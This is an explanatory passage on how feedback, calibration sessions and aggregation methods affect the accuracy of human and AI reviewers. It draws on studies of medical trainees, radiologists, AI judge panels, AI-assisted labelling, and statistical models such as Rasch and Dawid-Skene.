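Medical training offers a better test of learning, because researchers can give doctors feedback on some patients and then test them on others. In Staal, Katarya and colleagues' *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023), interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from four conditions or "no abnormality". CT scans had confirmed the answers. The researchers randomly assigned the interns to receive no feedback, to learn only whether each diagnosis was correct, or to see the correct diagnosis with an explanation. All the interns then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

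Interns who received no feedback got 49% of the new X-rays right. Those who learned only whether they were correct got 65%, and those who also saw explanations got 68%. The effect sizes were 0.79 and 0.86 respectively, and the difference between the two kinds of feedback could easily be due to chance. This is direct evidence that feedback on confirmed diagnoses can improve accuracy on new cases, at least for beginners tested straight away.

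Feedback made no such difference in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (2021). Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues randomly assigned 69 trainee general practitioners to see or not see the correct diagnosis after each of 12 difficult written cases. Average accuracy was 0.43 with feedback and 0.42 without. Feedback also didn't bring the trainees' confidence closer to their accuracy, and it made them less confident about diagnoses they had got right. The cases were fictional, so accuracy was measured against answers set by experienced doctors rather than known outcomes.

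The two studies' results may differ because of what their participants could learn. Staal and colleagues' interns saw four examples of each of the five possible answers before the test. In Kuhn and colleagues' study, every case had a different diagnosis, from scarlet fever to multiple sclerosis, so recognising one would hardly help with the next. If this explanation is right, feedback should help a firm more with recurring mistakes, such as forecasts that ignore seasonal sales, than with one-off errors.

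### Finding cancer or copying the experts?

A trial with practising radiologists comes closest to separating accuracy from agreement with experts. In *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation* (Geller, Bogart and colleagues, 2014), 102 radiologists read a set of screening mammograms before and after training. They decided which women to recall for further tests and marked the suspicious area. The researchers compared their decisions with those of three experts and with whether each woman was diagnosed with cancer within a year.

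One group attended an eight-hour seminar that closely resembled a calibration session. The radiologists judged 40 cases separately, saw how the whole class had answered, and heard an expert explain the correct reading. A second group worked through the same cases alone on a DVD, with immediate feedback. The control group did neither, but everyone received a report comparing their first test with the experts' decisions and other participants' results. Most of the trained radiologists took the final test three to nine months after training.

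| Average change, in percentage points | Seminar | DVD | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities found that the experts would recall | +10.0 | +10.9 | +7.0 |
| Cancers found | +4.1 | +3.7 | +0.3 |
| Women without cancer correctly not recalled | −0.1 | +1.9 | +3.4 |

All three groups moved much closer to the experts' decisions than to the cancer diagnoses. The controls identified 7 points more of the cases the experts would recall, but almost no more cancers. Perhaps the radiologists learned the experts' habits more readily than they learned to recognise cancer. But the final test contained only 15 cancers, and the first test came in four versions of varying difficulty, so the pattern is only suggestive.

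Geller and colleagues conclude that the DVD worked. In their adjusted analysis, it raised the odds that a recalled case was cancer by a factor of 1.81 relative to the control group (confidence interval 1.01 to 3.23). This result looks fragile because the interval barely excludes no effect and, by a rough calculation from the group averages, the share of recalled cases that were cancer rose by about two percentage points in both the DVD and control groups.

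The seminar did no better. It didn't clearly help radiologists find more cancers than the controls did, and those who attended were less likely than the controls to correctly clear healthy women (odds ratio 0.79, confidence interval 0.65 to 0.95). Only 25 radiologists completed it, and the researchers moved people who couldn't attend into the other groups, so the groups were not fully randomized. Even so, the trial doesn't support the idea that a group discussion with experts will outperform private practice with feedback.

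Statistics about past performance may be even less useful. *Impact of an Educational Intervention Designed to Reduce Unnecessary Recall* (Carney, Abraham and colleagues, 2012) tested a one-hour online programme that showed radiologists their own recall and cancer-detection rates beside those of their peers. The programme didn't reduce recalls in their daily work. The main comparison had only 31 radiologists, so it could have missed a modest effect. But radiologists can't tell from a recall rate which mammograms they misread.

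Other studies of radiologists have been more positive. A review described in Health Imaging's *Supplemental training packs potential to improve performance in reading screening mammograms* found that recall rates improved in 83% of the studies that measured them in real screening, but the methods varied too much for the reviewers to tell which training worked best. *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance*, a study of audits in Dutch breast screening, could not separate the effect of an audit's recommendations from that of other changes.

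One hospital team combined peer comparison with known outcomes in its ordinary work. For seven months, ten breast radiologists reviewed their own recalled cases every week, including the biopsy results, compared their figures with the group's and discussed why they had recalled patients. Health Imaging's *Breast team cuts recall rates 2 easy ways while maintaining cancer-detection performance* reports fewer recalls without a loss in cancer detection, but the team had only its own earlier results for comparison.

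These weekly reviews covered only women the radiologists had recalled, so the radiologists learned about false alarms but not about cancers they had missed. A firm that checks forecasts only in the reports it sent out would likewise never find out which of the reports it held back were right.

### Almost no tests on AI outputs

Calibration exercises on AI outputs have nearly always measured success by agreement between reviewers or by expert opinion, as in the studies of voice assistants, medical summaries and mental health chatbots. They have so rarely been tested against known outcomes that the closest example isn't really a calibration session.

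Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) describe that experiment in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. They gave 20 physicians the medical histories of 20 real patients, each with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses. The researchers knew the patients' final diagnoses and chose the cases so that half the lists contained the right one. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list. The researchers hoped this prompt would keep those physicians from trusting the AI too much.

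The prompt didn't improve the physicians' diagnoses. Those who got it were right in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people. The prompted physicians accepted 87 of 100 lists that contained the right diagnosis, but also 64 of 100 that didn't. They had no feedback on these decisions, no discussion and no practice cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether a calibration session would have helped them reject more of the lists without the right diagnosis.

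## Can greater agreement make decisions worse?

A calibration session can make every reviewer more accurate and still make the panel's decisions worse if it leads the reviewers to make the same mistakes. Averaging their scores cancels out some of their individual mistakes, but not the ones they all share.

### Why shared mistakes matter more to a panel

Suppose each of $n$ reviewers makes errors with a standard deviation of $s$ points, and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of $r$ across reports. The sum of their errors has a variance of $ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2$, because each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of reviewers adds a covariance of $rs^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the error variance of the average:

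$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

The shared part, $s^2r$, stays the same however many reviewers the firm adds. Only the individual part, $s^2(1-r)$, shrinks as the panel grows. (A constant bias would add its square to the total.)

In this invented example, five analysts start with $s = 10$ and $r = 0.1$. A calibration session cuts $s$ to 8 but also teaches everyone the same misreading of the rubric, which raises $r$ to 0.6.

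| Error variance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 100 | 64 |
| Shared part | 10 | 38.4 |
| Individual part | 90 | 25.6 |
| Average of five analysts | 28 | 43.5 |

The panel has got worse even though every analyst has improved. A noise audit would show a large improvement because it measures only the individual part of the error.

The session helps when one or two analysts score each report. With two, it lowers the error variance from 55 to 51.2, but with three, it raises the variance from 40 to 46.9. In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page (2012) similarly concluded that a small group should consist mainly of the most accurate type of forecaster, and a large group mainly of the type whose members' forecasts are least alike.

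In this example, $r$ has to rise above about 0.30 before the panel of five gets worse. To find out whether that happens in practice, a researcher would need to have reviewers separately judge new cases with known outcomes, before and after calibration, and then correlate their errors. Correlating their scores wouldn't work, because good reviewers' scores rise and fall together whenever some reports really are better than others. Reference marks from the people who ran the calibration session couldn't replace the known outcomes, because reviewers may have copied those people's mistakes.

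Researchers can measure how correlated experts' errors are. Cooke and Kallen recorded whether each expert's estimates fell above or below the true values, and found that the experts in one study all tended to err in the same direction. But calibration studies have rarely, if ever, compared error correlations before and after training, so nobody knows how often a panel loses more accuracy from correlated errors than it gains from its members' improvement.

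### Panels of AI judges

Researchers have measured shared errors more thoroughly in AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones:

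$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. The majority of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. The majority was wrong on 9.1% of items when all nine models agreed and on 36.9% when at least one dissented. Agreement was still a good sign, but a much weaker one than agreement among nine independent models would have been.

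Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth about four to six independent votes. This fits the argument in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) that varied human reviewers' errors partly cancel out, while AI models trained on similar data tend to share theirs. However, the comparison favours people because it treated the human majority's answers as correct, so it didn't count mistakes that most people made.

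High correlation isn't always a reason to reject a panel. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with the reference labels in two datasets.

| Dataset and judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
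| RewardBench, three leading commercial models | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, five small open models | 65% | 0.29 | 69.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, three leading commercial models | 71% | 0.60 | 68.0% |

On RewardBench, the commercial models shared far more of their errors than the small models did, but made so few that their majority vote was much better. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they were individually 6 points more accurate than the small models, but their majority vote was no better. The one-point gap between the two majority votes is three of 300 pairs, and the panels differed in size, so this is only weak evidence of the effect in the invented example.

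Hossain and colleagues also show that if a few judges share a blind spot, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. A firm should therefore also look at which cases its reviewers get wrong together.

### Following the senior voice

Reviewers may agree because they have all adopted one person's view. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports how scientists scored applications for US health research grants. Before discussion, individual reviewers barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08. After discussion, alpha was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. Each panel had settled on its own view of the applications, so an application's result still depended on which panel reviewed it.

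The meetings give some members much more influence than others. Usually three scientists read an application in detail and announce their scores. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019) explain in *Laughter and the Chair* that the other panelists anchor their own scores to these. Deferring to the people who studied the application may be sensible, but the panel's average then reflects little more than three opinions, however many people vote.

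Exam marking shows a related effect. Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Rater accuracy and training group effects in Expert- and Supervisor-based monitoring systems*, analysed 567 examiners in 110 teams in England and found that examiners' accuracy depended partly on who led their team. The effect was greater when the researchers measured accuracy against marks agreed by experts than against supervisors' judgments of the correct mark. That would make sense if some teams had picked up their leader's personal standard, because leaders can't easily spot a mistake they share with their team.

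### Criteria that are too easy to agree on

A firm can also raise agreement by asking an easier question. Analysts A and C disagreed about the market report's sources because one of them objected to a trade association's press release. If the firm replaced the criterion "quality of sources" with "cites at least five sources", they would agree, but a report based on five press releases would get full marks.

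The analysts would stop disagreeing because they no longer judged the sources, and they would all miss the same fault. The television researchers who put home videos in the same category as a crime series had a similar problem. To check for this problem, the firm could compare verdicts under the old and new rubrics with later outcomes, or with the overall judgment of an expert who uses neither rubric. If agreement rises but the match with outcomes gets worse, the new rubric leaves out something important.

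### When every reviewer sees the same AI answer

An AI verdict shown to everyone can introduce the same mistake into every review. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide whether 200 Instagram posts were sponsored. Seven people saw only the captions, and eight saw the captions with ChatGPT's explanations of why each post might or might not be an advertisement. Four people worked under both conditions. The share of posts on which everyone agreed rose from about 46.5% without explanations to 54.5% with them.

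The study reports that accuracy also improved, but it measured accuracy only on posts with an open disclosure such as "#ad". Accuracy on those posts rose from 90.6% to 93.8%, a difference of about one post, because there were only about 30 of them. The study had no reliable answer key for undisclosed advertisements, which were harder to spot.

People's labels also moved towards ChatGPT's. Among the four people who worked under both conditions, the majority verdict matched ChatGPT's on 78.5% of posts when they worked without explanations and 87% when they had them. The researchers had told ChatGPT to favour "sponsored" when uncertain, and the share of posts people labelled sponsored rose from 54.6% to 59.8%. The rise may have been an improvement, because earlier labels by law students suggested that about 65% were sponsored, though the students had used a different definition.

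A larger, preregistered experiment found a much stronger effect. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to label the themes in quotes from community conversations, with five workers for each quote. Without AI suggestions, a majority of the five applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers saw the suggestions, a majority applied 81% to 87% of them, depending on the interface. All five workers applied 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and up to 38% with them.

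The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for vaccination when people labelled unaided, with 4 occurrences, but it appeared 19 times when they saw GPT-4's labels. Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the assisted labels. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers were the same.

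The panel formula shows when this kind of influence does harm. Suppose the five uncalibrated analysts each move halfway towards an AI grader's score, and the grader's errors also have a standard deviation of 10 but are unrelated to theirs. Each analyst's error variance falls from 100 to 50, but the panel's rises from 28 to 32. The panel's error variance would fall only if the standard deviation of the AI's errors were below about 9.2. If the analysts scored alone and the firm added the same AI's score as a sixth vote, the panel's error variance would fall to about 22.

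Some AI assistance makes individual reviewers more accurate. In Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues' *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), 66 law students checked whether debt-collection cases met seven legal requirements. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to see AI recommendations with citations to the relevant passages in the case files. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster than the others. The researchers measured accuracy against the majority judgment of three trained annotators. Students caught most of the incorrect recommendations but followed some.

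The citations probably helped, because a student could look up a payment date in the file, while Schroeder's workers had no such way to check whether a theme applied. But Worledge and colleagues measured individual accuracy, so their results don't show whether a panel of assisted students would have improved as much.

Experts with plenty of their own information may hardly defer to an algorithm. In Lee, Alvero and colleagues' *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), admissions officers at a selective US university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The two models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scale, but a more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Every officer saw a score, so the experiment can't show how decisions would differ without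 one.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude from their review that algorithmic risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. There is little evidence on when overriding a score improves the decision, so frequent overrides don't show that judges are good at catching the algorithm's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that most research shows people can't reliably perform this kind of oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence that people rely too much on AI in tasks including medical diagnosis, though how much seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

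A firm can't assume that its reviewers will behave like the online workers or the admissions officers. It could test how they respond by showing the AI's verdict to a random half of them and comparing the two groups' errors on cases with known outcomes.

### Is disagreement error or information?

The panel formula assumes that each case has a correct score. Some researchers argue that reviewers' differences on questions of value are information that an organisation should keep. Others reply that the people affected by a decision are entitled to one standard.

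Forty of a company's 100 moderators might remove a post as hateful, while the other 60 would leave it up. If the company trains all of them to leave it up, its records will look the same as for a post that nobody minded. The 40 may include most of the moderators from the group that the post mocks, who recognise an insult that the others miss. The company would then be discarding their expertise and imposing the majority's values, perhaps without anyone having decided to.

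Variety also makes reviewers harder to exploit. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* points out that a trick that fools one human reviewer may not fool the next, but a trick that fools a widely used AI reviewer works wherever that reviewer is used. Human reviewers who all follow the same checklist could have the same weakness. Written rules also can't anticipate every situation, so judges and social workers need some discretion to respond to a person's circumstances, as Green explains.

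The case for one standard, like the complaint about uneven criminal sentences, rests on the principle that similar cases should be treated alike. If each post goes to a single moderator who follows their own views, 40 of 100 identical posts will be removed, and which ones will depend only on who was on duty. Nobody chose these moderators to impose their personal values on strangers. Green, who defends discretion, accepts that it can lead to biased or arbitrary treatment. People can also read a published standard, criticise it and campaign to change it, which they can't do with 100 private ones.

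Greater agreement can make decisions worse when several competent reviewers judge each case and someone combines their verdicts, because differences in outlook can improve the result. An accountant and an industry specialist, for example, will notice different faults in a market report, and training them to give identical scores would make one of them redundant. Consistency matters much more when a single reviewer's verdict decides what happens to someone.

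Röttger and colleagues' distinction between collecting opinions and enforcing a policy applies here too. The company needs to hear the 40 moderators' objections while it drafts the rule, but once it settles the rule, all the moderators should apply it the same way.

This doesn't settle cases that the people who wrote the rule failed to foresee. Green describes equal treatment and attention to individual circumstances as goals that necessarily conflict, with no objectively right balance between them. Still, an organisation can ask a dissenting reviewer for a reason that would apply to every similar case. A moderator might leave up a post containing a slur because its author was quoting an attacker, and the company could add that exception to the rule for everyone. If the moderator is just more tolerant of slurs, that shouldn't change the verdict for the next person who posts one.

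## How can disagreement be used to improve decisions?

Disagreement can show an organisation what to fix, but the remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting the rubric won't help if a reviewer understands it but scores harshly, and adjusting a reviewer's scores won't help if the rubric is unclear. The pattern of verdicts usually gives a first clue to the cause.

| What the verdicts show | Likely cause | Remedy |
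|---|---|---|
| One reviewer scores nearly every case lower than the others do | Harshness | Adjust the scores |
| One reviewer often differs from the others, in no fixed direction | Less skill or care | Give that reviewer's verdicts less weight, or retrain |
| Confident reviewers split over the same kind of case | An unclear rule | Rewrite the rubric |
| Reviewers are unsure of their own verdicts | Missing information | Supply it |
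| Small differences with no pattern | Occasion noise | Combine several verdicts |

### Adjusting for harshness

If reviewers differ only in harshness, a firm can correct their scores afterwards, as English exam boards do for consistently severe examiners. In the noise audit of three reports, reviewer A averaged two points below the group and C two points above it. Adding two points to A's scores and subtracting two from C's would remove all the level noise, which was 86% of the total.

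This works because everyone scored the same reports. In ordinary work, reviewers see different ones, so a low average may mean that the reviewer is harsh or that the reports were bad. The many-facet Rasch model, which exam researchers have long used, separates the two explanations. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to scores that people and language models gave to summaries:

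$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of reviewer $r$, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on criterion $d$, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to get from score $c$ to the next one up. All four are on the same scale, measured in logits (logarithms of odds).

With pass/fail verdicts and equally hard criteria, the formula simplifies to "log odds of a pass = quality − severity". Suppose A and C have judged some of the same reports and disagreed on 84 criteria. C gave the pass on 74 of these and A on the other ten. The natural logarithm of 74/10 is 2, so A is 2 logits more severe than C. The quality of the reports doesn't affect this estimate, because it multiplies both reviewers' odds of a pass by the same amount and cancels out of the ratio. If average severity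 is zero, A is at +1 and C at −1.

Now A alone reviews report X and C alone reviews report Y.

| Report | Reviewer | Criteria passed | Log odds | Severity | Estimated quality | Expected passes from an average reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 5 of 10 | 0 | +1 | 1.00 | 7.3 of 10 |
| Y | C | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | −1 | −0.15 | 4.6 of 10 |

Y had the higher raw score, but X comes out ahead after the adjustment. (Ten criteria give only a rough estimate, so a gap of this size could still be due to chance.)

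The adjustment assumes that a reviewer is equally severe about everything. In the first market report, A was harsh only about sources, so a general correction would distort A's other marks. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model, instead of changing the model until it fits the data. A firm can check the fit by comparing each score with the model's prediction and looking for criteria on which a reviewer's scores are repeatedly lower or higher than predicted.

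Reviewers also need some cases in common, either directly or through a colleague who shares cases with each of them. If A saw only one AI system's reports and C saw only another's, nobody could tell a harsh reviewer from a bad system. Even with plenty of overlap, the model corrects everyone's scores towards the group's average severity, which may be too lenient.

### Estimating skill without an answer key

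Careless reviewers are harder to correct for because their errors go in both directions. With an answer key, the firm could count each reviewer's mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without an answer key, for patient records that several doctors had compiled.

It may seem impossible to learn who is right from verdicts alone, but agreement between pairs of reviewers contains the necessary information if their errors are independent. Suppose each reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad outputs. If reviewers $i$ and $j$ are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, their agreement rate $a_{ij}$ satisfies

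$$2a_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

If A and B agree on 74% of outputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives $(2p_A-1)^2 = 0.64$, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. (A group that was wrong most of the time would produce the same agreement rates, so the firm also has to assume that its reviewers are mostly right.)

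Dawid and Skene's method is more general, since it allows a reviewer to be better at recognising good outputs than bad ones. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos of people's engagement and boredom, sets out the steps:

1. Estimate the correct answer for each case from the reviewers' verdicts, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as correct and calculate each reviewer's error rates.
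3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle or a set number of rounds is reached.

In step 3, the probability that the correct answer is $k$ is proportional to

$$\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common answer $k$ is, and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is how often reviewer $j$ gives the verdict $y_j$ when $k$ is correct. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), work through an example with two categories, which could stand for faulty and sound reports. One report in five is faulty.

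| Reviewer | Fails a faulty report | Fails a sound report | Verdict on this report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Fail |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Fail |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Pass |

The report is probably sound, even though reviewers 1 and 2 failed it and only reviewer 3 passed it. The calculation gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for "faulty" and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for "sound", so the probability that it's faulty is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. The probability is this low because reviewers 1 and 2 fail many sound reports, while reviewer 3 rarely passes a faulty one.

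The method can therefore make cheap labels more useful. Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to crowdworkers' labels for the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 workers per item, and got a probability for every answer. Collecting these labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach with trained annotators.

In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), with three labels per item and no hostile annotators, the method recovered 88.7% of the correct labels and majority vote recovered 85.4%. When annotators made different kinds of mistakes on different categories, the method recovered 88.1% and majority vote 79.4%. Simulated annotators are an easier test than real reviewers, who may learn the same mistakes from one another.

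The method's key assumption, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, is that reviewers' responses are independent once the correct answer is known. Suppose B and C both misread the rubric in the same way. Their accuracy is still 80% and 70%, but they now agree with each other on 80% of outputs instead of 62%. The pairwise calculation then estimates accuracy at 97% for B, 82% for C and 75% for A. A is the most accurate of the three but now ranks last because A doesn't share the others' mistake.

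Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method on panels of AI judges with correlated errors. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent judges with similar individual error rates would have achieved, and neither this method nor weighting judges by accuracy closed more than 11% of that gap. On one dataset, all nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, so no weighting of their votes could have produced the right answer on those items. A firm that uses the method should include some cases with known outcomes, to check whether the reviewers the method rates highly are accurate.

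### Unclear rules and missing information

If a rubric leaves unclear whether a press release counts as a source, someone has to write the rule, because statistics can't supply it. Someone also has to find missing facts, such as a patient's age. Missing information was one of the few clear influences on disagreement in HealthBench.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) designed a way to tell whether reviewers' scores differ because the reviewers are unsure or because they disagree. Each reviewer marks the range of scores they would accept instead of giving a single score. Wide ranges show that the reviewers are unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. Narrow ranges on different parts of the scale show that the reviewers are sure of their verdicts but disagree.

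If reviewer $i$ marks a range from $l_i$ to $u_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, ambiguity is the average width, $u_i - l_i$. Disagreement compares how much the ranges overlap with how much they would overlap by chance:

$$M_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{\text{overlap}_{ij}}{u_i-l_i} - (u_j-l_j)\right)$$

The second term is needed because wide ranges overlap easily. If one analyst marks a report 50–60 and another marks it 75–85, its ambiguity is 0.1 and its disagreement is 0.1, which is worse than chance. If both mark it 45–85, ambiguity rises to 0.4 and disagreement falls to −0.6.

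Chen and Zhang tested a separate remedy for each problem. Online workers rated the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with five people rating each item. Other workers rated the same items with added context: an example sentence for each word, or the comment the writer was replying to. A third set got extra guidelines instead of context. Small groups had written these guidelines after discussing their disagreements. One guideline, for example, was that criticizing policies rather than people isn't toxic.

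| Remedy | Measured on | Word pairs | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Ambiguity of the most ambiguous 10% | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Guidelines | Disagreement on the most disputed 10% | −22.2% | −11.2% |

Each of these groups had only five items, chosen because their first scores were extreme, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway when new people rated them. But context didn't clearly reduce disagreement on the disputed items, and guidelines didn't clearly reduce ambiguity on the ambiguous ones, which suggests that the remedies had specific effects.

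Applying the same remedy to every item worked less well. Adding context to all items reduced ambiguity but slightly raised average disagreement, by 2.1% for words and 3.5% for comments, though neither rise met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Applying the guidelines to all items didn't help, and it made the most disputed word pairs more ambiguous, perhaps because people had more kinds of similarity to consider. When Chen and Zhang then simulated giving each remedy only to the items that seemed to need it, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but neither drop was statistically significant.

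The evidence for targeting is therefore promising but thin, and the experiment didn't measure accuracy. Still, asking analysts for a range takes little effort. If they give wide ranges for a report, the firm should look for missing information before it calls a meeting. Chen and Zhang cite earlier work in which discussion failed to resolve cases that lacked context.

Some organisations rewrite a rubric when the agreement coefficient is low. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, propose that a company revise the rubric, not the AI system, whenever kappa is below 0.6. This stops the company from blaming the system for a vague criterion. But kappa can also be low because almost every output passes, so the company should read the disputed cases before rewriting a rule that may already be clear.

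### Turning several verdicts into one

Some disagreement will remain, and the organisation still needs a verdict. For numerical scores, the usual method is to average them. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2023), applied their model of bias, information and noise to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts to find out why averaging helps. For untrained people forecasting 30 days ahead, averaging reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by 0.07. It also increased bias and lost some information, which worsened the score by 0.02, for a net improvement of 0.05.

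Averaging loses information because it treats every difference between reviewers as noise. Suppose an event has a 50% chance on the evidence everyone shares, and two analysts each hold a separate piece of evidence that raises their own estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but if the two pieces are independent, together they multiply the odds by (0.7/0.3)², which gives a probability of 84%.

The extra bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so errors near either end pull the average towards the middle. Satopää and colleagues recommend a "probit average", which converts each probability to a point on the bell curve's unlimited scale, averages those points and converts the result back. Forecasts of 60% and 99% have an ordinary average of 79.5% but a probit average of about 90%. In their data, the probit average reduced noise while leaving bias and information roughly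 unchanged.

Prediction markets, in which forecasters bet on events, improved all three components, but they are expensive to run. A cheaper approach is to share the relevant facts with everyone before they give their estimates. Most of the remaining disagreement is noise, which averaging is good at removing.

When verdicts are pass/fail, three reviewers can vote. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The firm can get the same verdicts with less work by asking two reviewers and bringing in the third only if they disagree, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. The first two will disagree on 32% of reports, so each report needs 2.32 reviews on average instead of three.

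A senior reviewer who is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy to 92.8% as the third reviewer. But the senior reviewer never sees the 4% of reports on which the other two make the same mistake, because they agree. More mistakes go undetected when the first two reviewers share more errors.

A panel can improve decisions even when its members share errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labels for products in online shops, 21 AI judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any single judge. Error correlations averaged 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for the same one.

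| Method | Suits | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Scores that differ mainly through noise | Every reviewer scores every case | Loses facts that only one reviewer knows |
| Majority vote | Categories | At least three reviews per case | Ignores differences in skill |
| Third reviewer after a split | Categories, when time is short | Two reviews, sometimes three | Misses errors that the first two share |
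| Discussion | Reviewers who know different things | Everyone's time at once | A senior or confident member can dominate |

An organisation can combine these methods. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI labels the cases it uses to calibrate its AI judges. A senior expert settles ordinary disputes, and the company revises a standard when disputes over it recur. If a clearer rule wouldn't resolve the disagreement, a larger group considers the case and takes a majority vote if it can't agree. This division of labour is sensible, but most of the authors work for the company, and they don't compare this procedure's results with those of a simpler one.

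### Choosing cases for a second review

Few organisations can have several people review every case, so it would help to know in advance which cases need it. Koshy and colleagues built Venire, a tool for volunteer moderators on Reddit, to identify these cases. Its AI model learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to vote, and predicts how the whole team would vote on a new comment. When the model predicts disagreement, Venire suggests sending the comment to a panel.

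They tested the idea by simulation on two sets of comments that several people had already rated. For each comment sent to a panel, the simulation drew a second opinion at random, and a third if the first two differed. They then checked how often the result matched the majority opinion among all the raters.

On a large set of toxicity ratings, the simulation came close to the consistency of full panel review after sending just over 30% of comments to a panel. It had to send about 60% in the other, more realistic test, where 34 online workers applied a real rule against rudeness from the debating forum r/ChangeMyView and the model had far less data to learn from.

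The best way to choose comments wasn't to pick those most likely to divide people. That strategy barely improved consistency. It worked better to pick comments on which the first reviewer's verdict conflicted with the predicted majority. Suppose 60% of moderators would remove one comment and 80% would remove another, and in both cases the first moderator happens to keep it. A panel will reverse that decision only if the next two moderators both vote to remove, which has a 36% chance for the evenly disputed comment and a 64% chance for the other. Second reviews therefore do most good when a reviewer is out of step with a fairly clear majority. (The apartment-price experiment, in which people revised their estimates most usefully after seeing pairs that conflicted with the majority, points the same way.)

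Venire's model is not very good at predicting disputes. On the toxicity data it was right about 70% to 73% of the time, but always guessing "no dispute" would have been right about 70% of the time, because only around 30% of the comments were disputed. On the r/ChangeMyView comments, the model and people who tried to predict disputes were both right 62% of the time, and the published error rates imply that always guessing "no dispute" would have been right about 61% of the time. The model did rank disputed comments above undisputed ones 69% to 74% of the time on the toxicity data and about 63% of the time on r/ChangeMyView, compared with 50% for random guessing.

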